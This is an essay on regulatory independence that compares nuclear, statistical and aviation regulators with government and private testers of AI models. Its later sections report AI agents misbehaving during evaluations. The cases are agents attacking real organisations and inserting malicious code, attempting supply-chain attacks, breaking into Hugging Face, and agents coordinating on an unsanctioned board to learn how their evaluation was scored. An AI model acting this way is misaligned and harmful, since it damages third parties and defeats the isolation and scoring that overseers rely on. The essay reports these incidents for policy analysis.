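Japan's nuclear regulator before 2011 and Argentina's statistics office after 2007 answered to governments that had reasons to prefer inaccurate findings, whereas the regulators that earned trust mostly answered to governments that wanted accurate ones. In the United States, the aviation regulator depended heavily on the manufacturer it supervised. A fourth case, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, is still unfolding. The president dismissed its head in 2025 over figures that nobody has shown to be false.

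### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant and destroyed the pumps and most of the generators that cooled its reactors. Fuel melted in three reactors. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed the plant for much smaller waves, and the government's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had accepted the design. NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also housed the agency that promoted nuclear power.

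Fukushima Daiichi's licence assumed a maximum wave of 3.1 metres. In 2002 TEPCO raised its own estimate to 5.7 metres, which was higher than the ground where the seawater pumps stood. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) reports that the regulator, NISA, neither updated the licence nor reviewed the new calculation. A senior official confirmed to Acton and Hibbs that NISA had not commissioned or reviewed any study of how far a tsunami would run up the slope at the plant. The 2011 tsunami was about 13 metres high just before it reached land, and the water rose to 14 or 15 metres above sea level across much of the site.

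NISA had several warnings. Nine years before the accident it asked TEPCO to simulate a powerful tsunami, and TEPCO refused, according to court testimony reported by The Japan Times (2018). In 2006 NISA and several utilities held a study session on tsunamis, and a paper from it noted that a 14-metre wave could knock out the plant's power equipment (The Japan Times, *NISA, Tepco knew in ’06 of Fukushima tsunami threat*, 2012). In June 2009 the seismologist Yukinobu Okamura asked a government panel reviewing the plant why it had ignored a huge tsunami that struck the region in the year 869. A TEPCO executive rebuffed him, and NISA went on to declare the plant safe, according to a news report summarised by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

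TEPCO had by then simulated a repeat of the 869 earthquake. Its 2008 results suggested that water could run up more than 15 metres. The company doubted them, did not follow them up and told NISA only at a meeting on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident. *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012) describes the meeting, where NISA's head of earthquake safety asked for a speedy response. The agency ordered nothing, and TEPCO promised a new assessment by October.

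The failure began with the choice of what to examine, because the official safety guidelines did not mention tsunamis explicitly until 2006. NISA then failed to get the information it needed from TEPCO, and did not act on it when it finally came. Better technical work would have helped, since international guidance had called for computer modelling of tsunamis from 1983. But Okamura had already given the government competent advice, and it made no difference. Outsiders could read the published research on the 869 tsunami but could not see TEPCO's simulation, which would have given them a figure for one plant instead of a general concern about the coast.

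A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa concluded in July 2012 that the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear disaster was man-made. It found that the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator, had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at the site, and that the industry had captured its regulators.

Political control alone does not explain why Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, failed to ensure that plants were prepared for flooding. France's regulator also answered to ministers, including the industry minister, until a 2006 law made it independent. Yet after a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in 1999, it ordered all 19 French nuclear power stations to reassess their flood defences. The improvements took seven years and cost the owner 110 million euros. Japanese experts knew about Blayais but did not rigorously re-examine their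 own plants. Acton and Hibbs think NISA's dependence on industry may have been an even bigger problem than its place in the ministry. Senior regulators took jobs at the utilities, and utility staff worked on loan at NISA's technical support body.

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA. The cabinet had proposed a new body under the Environment Ministry, but members of parliament replaced that plan with a bill for a "highly independent authority", according to the NRA. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for fixed terms with parliament's consent, and can dismiss them only on grounds listed in the law. Parliament also gave the NRA the power to make old plants meet new standards, which NISA had lacked. In 2024 the NRA blocked a reactor restart for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

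### Argentina's inflation figures

Argentina's inflation rate passed 12 per cent in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. According to *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo 2021), the government first tried to identify the shops where the statistics office, INDEC, collected prices. In January 2007 it took direct control of INDEC and dismissed the people responsible for the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 9.7 per cent that year, although by December, people surveyed expected 30 per cent.

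The economist Alberto Cavallo measured Argentine prices in a way that the government could not obstruct. Every day a program visited the website of the country's largest supermarket and recorded the price of everything on sale. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, averaged the price changes within each category, such as milk, and combined the categories using INDEC's own weights. Between October 2007 and March 2011, online prices rose by an average of 20.14 per cent a year, while the official figure for the same kinds of goods was 8.38 per cent.

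To test whether supermarket websites were a reliable guide to inflation, Cavallo used the same method in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. The average online rate was close to the official one in all four countries. Chile's online rate was 3.00 per cent and its official rate 3.19, while Venezuela's were 27.43 and 29.38. In Argentina, prices at a second supermarket, with wealthier customers, also rose much faster than INDEC reported, as did prices of goods under price controls. An index that counted only a third of each day's online inflation closely matched the official series. Cavallo concluded that officials were probably reducing the final total, which few employees saw, rather than altering thousands of individual prices.

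If so, the distortion came at the fourth act of oversight, reading the result, after INDEC's staff had collected real prices. More skilled staff would not have helped, because the government had removed the people who were using their skills. Outsiders saw the problem within months. The government acted as if it knew the true inflation rate, raising the minimum wage by about 25 per cent in both 2011 and 2012.

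The Argentine government also punished people who published honest inflation estimates. In February 2011 several economists received letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with prison if they continued. Most economists who were threatened stopped. Seven provinces, which depended on money from the central government, announced that they would stop publishing their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress then began to release a monthly average of the private estimates, because they had parliamentary immunity.

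In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina for inaccurate data, its first such censure of any member. The censure had little force, since Argentina had repaid its IMF loans in 2006 and was not asking for new ones. INDEC introduced a new index in 2014, but economists soon doubted it too. The figures became reliable only after an opposition candidate, Mauricio Macri, won the presidency in late 2015. INDEC's new managers suspended the index and published a rebuilt one in June 2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November.

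The theory of easily checked promises assumes that people will punish a government they catch breaking one. Argentine shoppers could see prices rising much faster than INDEC admitted, yet President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner won re-election in October 2011 with 54 per cent of the vote. Voters may have had other reasons to support her, such as rising wages, and some of the harm was hard for shoppers to see. INDEC used its false food prices to calculate extreme poverty, and reported a rate of 2.5 per cent of the population in early 2011. Cavallo used online prices and estimated 6.69 per cent.

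### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX, a new version of Boeing's best-selling jet, in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

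The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers do much of the certification work. Some employees paid by Boeing examine Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf. Flying became much safer during the decades this arrangement was in place. But with the 737 MAX, Boeing was in a hurry to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reported that a congressional investigation listed that pressure among the main causes of what went wrong, along with concealment and Boeing's influence over the FAA.

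The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes how FAA staff did not receive information they needed about MCAS, a Boeing flight-control program. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, but the FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know this when they agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about problems and did not report them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the employees in this role reported perceiving potential undue pressure.

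Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but Boeing conceded part of it in a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, admitting that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

This was a failure of independence from industry, and no minister had asked for it. It occurred mainly at the second and third acts, because the company controlled the information and did much of the testing. An FAA head whom the president could not dismiss would have known no more. Better technical work could have helped, since a competent engineer with the full design might well have objected to a powerful program that relied on one sensor. Outsiders could not object before the first crash, because the design was confidential and airlines' pilots did not know the program existed.

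The FAA also failed at the sixth act. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second crash, China's politically controlled aviation regulator was the first to ground the plane. Most other countries grounded it before the United States did on 13 March 2019.

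### The US Bureau of Labor Statistics after August 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the US Labor Department, publishes the national figures on jobs, unemployment and consumer prices. On 1 August 2025 it reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, saying the numbers were "rigged" (Economic Policy Institute, *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*).

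Nobody has produced evidence that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) rigged its figures, and outsiders have good ways to check. BLS estimates the number of jobs from a monthly survey of about 120,000 employers and publishes its method. Many employers reply late, so it revises each estimate twice on a fixed timetable. Once a year it also adjusts the survey figures to match a nearly complete count from the unemployment insurance tax records that employers file with the states. If a commissioner invented jobs, a gap between the survey figures and that count would therefore appear within a year or so, and state officials hold the underlying records. For inflation, economists can compare the official index with online prices, as Cavallo did in Argentina.

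These checks have continued to work since the dismissal. In February 2026 BLS cut its estimate of job growth in 2025, the first year of Trump's second term, from 584,000 to 181,000. Outsiders also caught an apparently unintended distortion. A government shutdown prevented BLS from collecting prices in October 2025. When it published the November inflation rate, economists noticed within hours that its method in effect assumed that rents had not risen in October, which made inflation look lower.

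Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer was E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of BLS. Economists on the left and right objected, and the White House withdrew the nomination within two months. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, a career BLS economist. The president could dismiss a commissioner alone but needed Senate consent to appoint a new one. Keefer and Stasavage's argument about veto players implies that this requirement should restrain a president more than publicity does, though both contributed here.

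The bureau still seems to have lost some trust because of the dismissal. In *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) found that measures of uncertainty about economic policy rose sharply afterwards. They converted this rise into lost economic output and estimated that trust in official statistics is worth about $25 for every $1 of the BLS budget. The estimate is very rough. The dismissal came on the same day as a bad jobs report and a day after Trump announced new tariffs, both of which could have worried investors. Erica Groshen is also a former BLS commissioner.

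Budget pressure may do more damage to the figures than any attempt to falsify them. BLS had already stopped collecting prices in three cities before the dismissal because it lacked staff. In mid-2025, it based about a third of its estimates for missing prices on data from outside the local area. *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, July 2026) reported that cuts had hit BLS and the Census Bureau hard and that experts expected the lost skills to take time to replace. This is pressure on the third act, running the test. BLS publishes how many prices it estimates and how many employers answer its surveys, so users can see the quality fall, but they cannot fix the staff shortage.

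### Detecting a false result and forcing its correction

Outsiders detect a false result when they have good evidence that it is wrong or that something important is missing. Correction happens later, if at all, when the body withdraws the result or the people relying on it change course. In Argentina, detection took less than a year and correction took more than eight, so perfect measurement from the first day would have shortened the episode very little.

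The 737 MAX's fault took longer to detect than to act on. Almost 20 months passed between certification and the crash that revealed the fault. Another 157 people died in the four and a half months between that crash and the grounding of the fleet. At Fukushima, Okamura identified the gap in the safety review 21 months before the tsunami, but nobody filled it.

Open methods and repeatable tests mainly help people detect failures sooner. Correcting those failures requires someone with both the power and a reason to force the correction. American regulators got Volkswagen to confess by refusing to approve its next models. NIST, however, kept Dual_EC_DRBG for six years after cryptographers exposed the possible back door. Airlines worldwide had to stop flying the 737 MAX because many governments could close their own airspace to it. The IMF had accurate figures for Argentina but almost no leverage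 over the country.

If a false test result suits the minister in charge of an AI tester, someone outside that minister's control has to correct it, such as a court or a foreign government that can keep the model out of its market. The correction also has to come quickly because, unlike an old inflation rate that statisticians can recalculate, a model cannot be recalled once the public has downloaded its files.

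### An independent regulator that a company deceived

Formal independence does not guarantee that a regulator will detect deception either. Japan's reformed nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), was deceived for years about the Hamaoka plant on the Pacific coast. Seismologists expect a very large earthquake in the area, and the plant's reactors have been shut since 2011. The owner, Chubu Electric Power, asked the NRA in 2014 and 2015 to review two of them for a restart. In September 2023, after nine years of review, the NRA accepted Chubu's figure for a crucial number, the strongest shaking that the plant might have to survive. The figure was 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, according to Xinhua's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026).

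Chubu had told the NRA that it simulated 20 sets of earthquake waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. But its employees first picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that a committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208. The records for the other 17 were too incomplete to judge. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that employees felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data.

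This was selective reporting, and repeating the calculation would not have revealed it, because a reviewer who averaged the 20 waves would have agreed with Chubu's choice. The NRA needed to see every wave the company had simulated, or to set the conditions for the 20 itself, as election officials in Colorado roll dice to choose which ballots to check. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) criticises Japanese regulation for a "homework" style, in which the regulator sets tasks and treats a plant as safe once the operator has passed them. Chubu's earlier conduct would not have aroused suspicion. In 2012, Acton and Hibbs had mentioned Hamaoka as a plant whose owner strengthened it against earthquakes beyond what the rules required.

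The NRA began to investigate in 2025, after a whistleblower came forward. Its commissioners' protection from ministers did not help find the fraud, because the pressure to cheat came from inside the company. That protection may have helped with the correction, since the government wants more reactors running and had an interest in a mild response. Chubu admitted in January 2026 that its employees might have chosen data in its favour. It withdrew its application eight months later, in September, and its president and chairman announced their resignations. *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (张, 2026) says Japanese media reported on 1 December that the NRA's staff had put the violation in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was likely before the end of the year. Correction took much longer in Argentina, where the false inflation figures lasted more than eight years after outsiders detected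 them.

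## How government testers and outside evaluators of AI have worked in practice

Governments have tested advanced AI models only since 2023, a short record compared with those of nuclear regulators and statistical offices. But it is long enough for a useful comparison of the American and British testers. Both work under political control, depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and often test the same models with the same software. In June 2026 officials told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments. The British institute kept publishing, and twice that year it disclosed its own mistakes.

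### What the American centre published

The American centre, then called CAISI, published its first evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared them with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from its task. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers. In a later report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, CAISI found heavy censorship in Chinese but little in English, Spanish or Arabic. CAISI also searched the records of its own past tests for models that had cheated, and published examples.

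CAISI's report of 1 May 2026 on DeepSeek V4 Pro is a useful test of how much outsiders could check. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was level with models that American companies had released two months earlier.

DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of, so anyone with enough computing power could run it. CAISI listed its settings and the limits it put on each attempt. It ran the longer tasks with Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. To make sure it was running the model properly, it also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one public science test. Whether outsiders could repeat the results varied from test to test:

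| Test | Can outsiders repeat it? | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions | Yes | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs into other languages (PortBench) | No, CAISI keeps it private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
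| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No, its makers hold this set back | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | In part, because the challenges come from a university's platform | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from a sample |

DeepSeek V4 came close to Opus 4.6 on the public tests and beat it in mathematics. Most of the gap between the two models came from the tests in the last three rows. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally and split each area's weight equally among its tests, so those three tests make up half the total weight of the nine that DeepSeek V4 took. Outsiders could therefore confirm most of the model's strong results, but had to trust CAISI for most of the weak ones.

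CAISI combined the results with a formula from research on school exams, in which the chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three-quarters of the time.

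CAISI had a legitimate reason to keep some tests private. Companies can train their models on published questions, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. DeepSeek had also chosen which tests to report. CAISI said it had fixed its own list before seeing any results, which would rule out choosing tests to make the model look bad. But it cited no public record of that choice, and its government had an interest in American models coming out ahead. In August, Congressman Khanna cited experts who thought China might be only three to six months behind. But Moonshot had released a stronger model, Kimi K3, since May, so their estimate does not show that CAISI was wrong then.

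### The instruction to stop publishing

In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order, and CAISI would continue testing for the government's own use. In May, the Commerce Department had removed its website's description of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

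The pause arose from concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This argument is serious because a detailed report on which attacks a model can complete, and with what prompting, could guide attackers. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, accepted the security concerns but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd argued that open findings help American researchers and that businesses had already learned from them about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. The security argument is much stronger for withholding the details of an attack than for withholding an overall score or a list of the models tested.

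CAISI continued to publish some research, so the Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November overstated the change when it said the centre had "stopped publishing its research". In July CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, nine days after finishing the work. CAISI and the British institute published a joint report on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's weights. The centre later reported on another Z.ai model and issued draft guidance for other testers.

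UK AISI and CAISI's joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gave specific results and was open about their limits. The testers reported that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 flaws in software that runs inside Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average. The testers noted that nobody was defending the simulated network and that their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone.

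NIST, the centre's parent institute, lists no evaluation of an American model after June among its publications. The latest it lists is a joint test with the British institute from before the centre changed its name in 2025. The centre's public reports had therefore concentrated on foreign competitors well before the instruction. Even if each report is accurate, Americans can learn little from the published record about the models they use most.

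According to Khanna, the centre also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to study both under the administration's own AI plan. Readers could notice the omission only because earlier reports had covered the subject, and they could not tell whether the centre had stopped running those tests or was withholding the results.

### A secret test and an unpublished framework

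President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, a week before news of the pause. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

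The Commerce Department and NIST have only a consulting role. This reverses the arrangement for encryption standards, where NIST publishes the standard and consults the NSA. Cryptographers could attack AES for decades because NIST had published the whole design. Outside experts cannot examine a classified test this way, so they could not tell if the NSA set the threshold in the wrong place.

The White House met its August deadline for a framework for carrying out the order. But it did not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to MeriTalk. A group of senators asked for an unclassified explanation, within 30 days, of the process and standards behind any limits on access to AI models (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still secret. The campaign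 group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, but the government had blacked out nearly all of their contents (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

Security is a weaker reason for withholding the framework than for withholding attack details. Knowing which officials review a model, how long they have and on what grounds they may object would not help anyone break into a computer. Without seeing those rules, outsiders cannot check whether the government treats companies it likes and companies it dislikes the same way. This was a practical concern in 2026, when the administration was in open dispute with Anthropic.

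### Little influence, and a move closer to the president

CAISI seems to have had little effect on the government's most important decisions about AI that summer. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre had apparently tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Elected leaders are entitled to overrule their technical staff on such decisions. But the centre's findings were not public, so voters could not tell whether the politicians had considered them.

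After the departures in April and July, the centre had only an acting head, and few people were in a position to defend it. In November, it became known that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry, while supporters hoped the move would bring more prominence and money.

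The supporters have a point. CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026, including a loan, and no agency or company is obliged to listen to it. The British institute has been both close to political leaders and influential. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer judged that the institute had more weight inside its government than CAISI had in Washington. However, the British institute kept publishing while it had access to the prime minister, whereas CAISI's staff moved closer to the president after officials had restricted what they could publish. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate AI policy, has no authority in statute, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so no law sets out what it may ask of CAISI.

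### The British institute's published record

Britain's AI Security Institute has no more legal protection than the American centre, but outsiders can see much more of its work. Anyone can download its testing software, Inspect, and read how it runs and scores a test. In autumn 2026 the institute also released optstop, a free tool that helps testers decide when they have repeated a test often enough. The institute publishes unfavourable findings about named American models. In September, for example, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did.

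On 1 December the institute published results from its hardest "cyber range", a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). The institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. It disclosed that the models' safeguards were off, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error had given the models more access at the start than intended.

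That error weakens the finding, because the models might have failed without the extra access. An outsider would have been unlikely to discover it, since the range ran on the institute's own computers. Readers know about the error only because the staff disclosed it, which is stronger evidence of their honesty than of effective checking.

On 4 August, the AI Security Institute reported a worse mistake. It had compared a new cyber range with an old one in 122 runs using seven models. In ten of those runs, AI agents with access to the open internet took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* counts 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute said its own choices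 had "to some degree" made the behaviour possible, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI acknowledged on 4 August that the institute had told it about the problem. The security expert Bruce Schneier praised the lessons the institute drew, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

This record shows that a tester under ministerial control can publish bad news quickly, even when the news embarrasses the tester, but not how the institute would behave if the news embarrassed ministers. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so a British minister loses little when their models look dangerous, just as few American politicians lost much when regulators caught Volkswagen. An alarming result about a company whose data centre the prime minister had just announced would be a harder case. The institute has no statutory duty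 to publish, so it could legally withhold such a result.

Company documents provide another partial record, since the companies choose what goes into them. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several weaknesses and the American centre with finding none.

Other governments' institutes could in principle check British or American results, but most lack the means. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the three published exercises in which national AI institutes tested models together. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. They did not establish whether Kenya could have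 repeated the test alone. To contradict a larger partner, an institute needs its own computing power and access to the model, in addition to taking part in the exercise.

### Outside investigators and the people who talk to them

Private evaluators depend on companies even more than governments do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor 2026), Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Hugging Face could detect the break-in without OpenAI's help, but it could not see why the agents had done it.

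METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Evaluators need a company's internal records of what its agents wrote and did to make findings like these. METR's work shows that an outside body can obtain embarrassing details from inside a company and publish them within weeks. But OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate, because the break-in was already public and the company needed someone else to confirm its account.

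On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

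Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the messages and the company's investigation are private. The effect on other employees may be much the same whoever is right. An outside evaluator needs the company's staff to explain which records exist and where a test went wrong. If employees think they could be fired for speaking frankly, the evaluator will learn less, even with the same formal access. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

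Some evaluators now work inside the laboratories. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to take in independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges. Anthropic then set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture. An embedded evaluator can see a model early and watch how the company tests it, which no outsider can do. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for evaluation organisations, report that disagreements over publishing have already arisen, and that short deadlines and limited information raise doubts about the quality of the results. The company still chooses its evaluator, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors under the old system.

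### Laws on private verification

American states have begun to regulate private evaluators. The usual name for one is an independent verification organisation, a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Three laws passed in 2026 differ mainly in whether a developer has to use one:

- Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May, sets up a pilot programme. The state may choose up to five expert organisations to assess AI systems against standards that the state sets.
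- Illinois's SB 315, from July, requires developers of the largest models to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028.
- California's SB 813, from September, lets a state agency designate organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. It does not require any developer to hire one.

Illinois's law is the strongest of the three because companies cannot opt out of an audit. California's could be useful if insurers or customers start asking for a designated organisation's approval, but a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to take part. None of the three depends on the president. The California agency that grants the designation does answer to another politician, the governor, but governors and presidents often want different things.

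Two federal proposals would restore the president's influence by having the executive branch license the private organisations. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would give licensing to CAISI, and the FRONTIER AI Act would give it to the Commerce Department. An administration that disliked an auditor's findings could then threaten the auditor's licence, and the public might never learn of the threat. Transformer reports that the draft act would require developers to hire a licensed auditor but not to follow its recommendations.

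Kalkar and colleagues cite two polls suggesting that Americans like the idea of independent checks. In a 2025 survey commissioned by Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification organisations, 56 per cent said they would entrust the design of AI safeguards to "independent subject matter experts", and 67 per cent had a favourable impression of such organisations. Quinnipiac University, which has no similar stake, found in 2026 that 86 per cent wanted compulsory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Few people would oppose independence or expertise in a survey, and the answers do not show whether the public would still trust an expert whom an AI company pays.

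### Four proposals for better testing

Specialists have proposed several ways to make AI testing more trustworthy. Taylor, who helped set up the American centre and now runs an AI company, wants the centre to publish a set of tests and results alongside the classified ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors in the NSA's process. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal office that would collect fees from AI companies and assign auditors to them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in July that the industry fund its own standards body.

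| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would test | Who could still apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set of tests | Congress | The centre's engineers, working alongside company teams | The president, who controls the centre |
| Federally funded research centres | The government | Non-profit research centres under government contract | The Defense Department, their sponsor |
| Clearinghouse | AI companies, through a fee they opt into | Accredited auditors whom the clearinghouse assigns | Companies that can leave; the president |
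| Industry-funded body | AI companies | The new body | The companies, through money and access |

Of the four proposals, only Taylor's is built around letting outsiders check the work. Federal agencies would buy AI systems only if the seller supplied evidence from the public tests, including what the testers checked, how they checked it and how uncertain the results were. NIST has certified encryption products for federal buyers in a similar way since 1995. Taylor rejects the objection that a public test teaches adversaries what to evade, arguing that cryptography settled this long ago and that people trust NIST's standards precisely because it developed them in the open.

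The comparison with ciphers works only partly, because a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows its design, but an AI test can lose its value once developers train on the questions. Instructions for a biological weapons test may also be dangerous to publish. The centre could still publish its methods, scores and list of test subjects while keeping the questions private, as it did with PortBench.

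The plan for research centres deals with a narrower fault in Executive Order 14409, which is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Assessors with security clearance could find mistakes without exposing secrets. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on AI companies for income. They would instead depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, and their findings would mostly stay classified. The plan would therefore improve the government's judgement but give the public little more evidence. Under the same proposal, NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner", so a rejected company could at least see the standard it had failed to meet.

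The clearinghouse resembles the part of the Gujarat reform that stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors. Its designers cite *Trump v. Slaughter* as a reason to rely on private auditors under federal supervision, now that federal agencies have lost much of their independence. The Gujarat experiment offers some support for the idea, but it could not show that changing who chooses and pays auditors would work without the rechecks and accuracy pay. Factories in Gujarat also could not opt out. A company that can stop paying the clearinghouse fee when it dislikes its auditor keeps much of the influence the clearinghouse is meant to remove.

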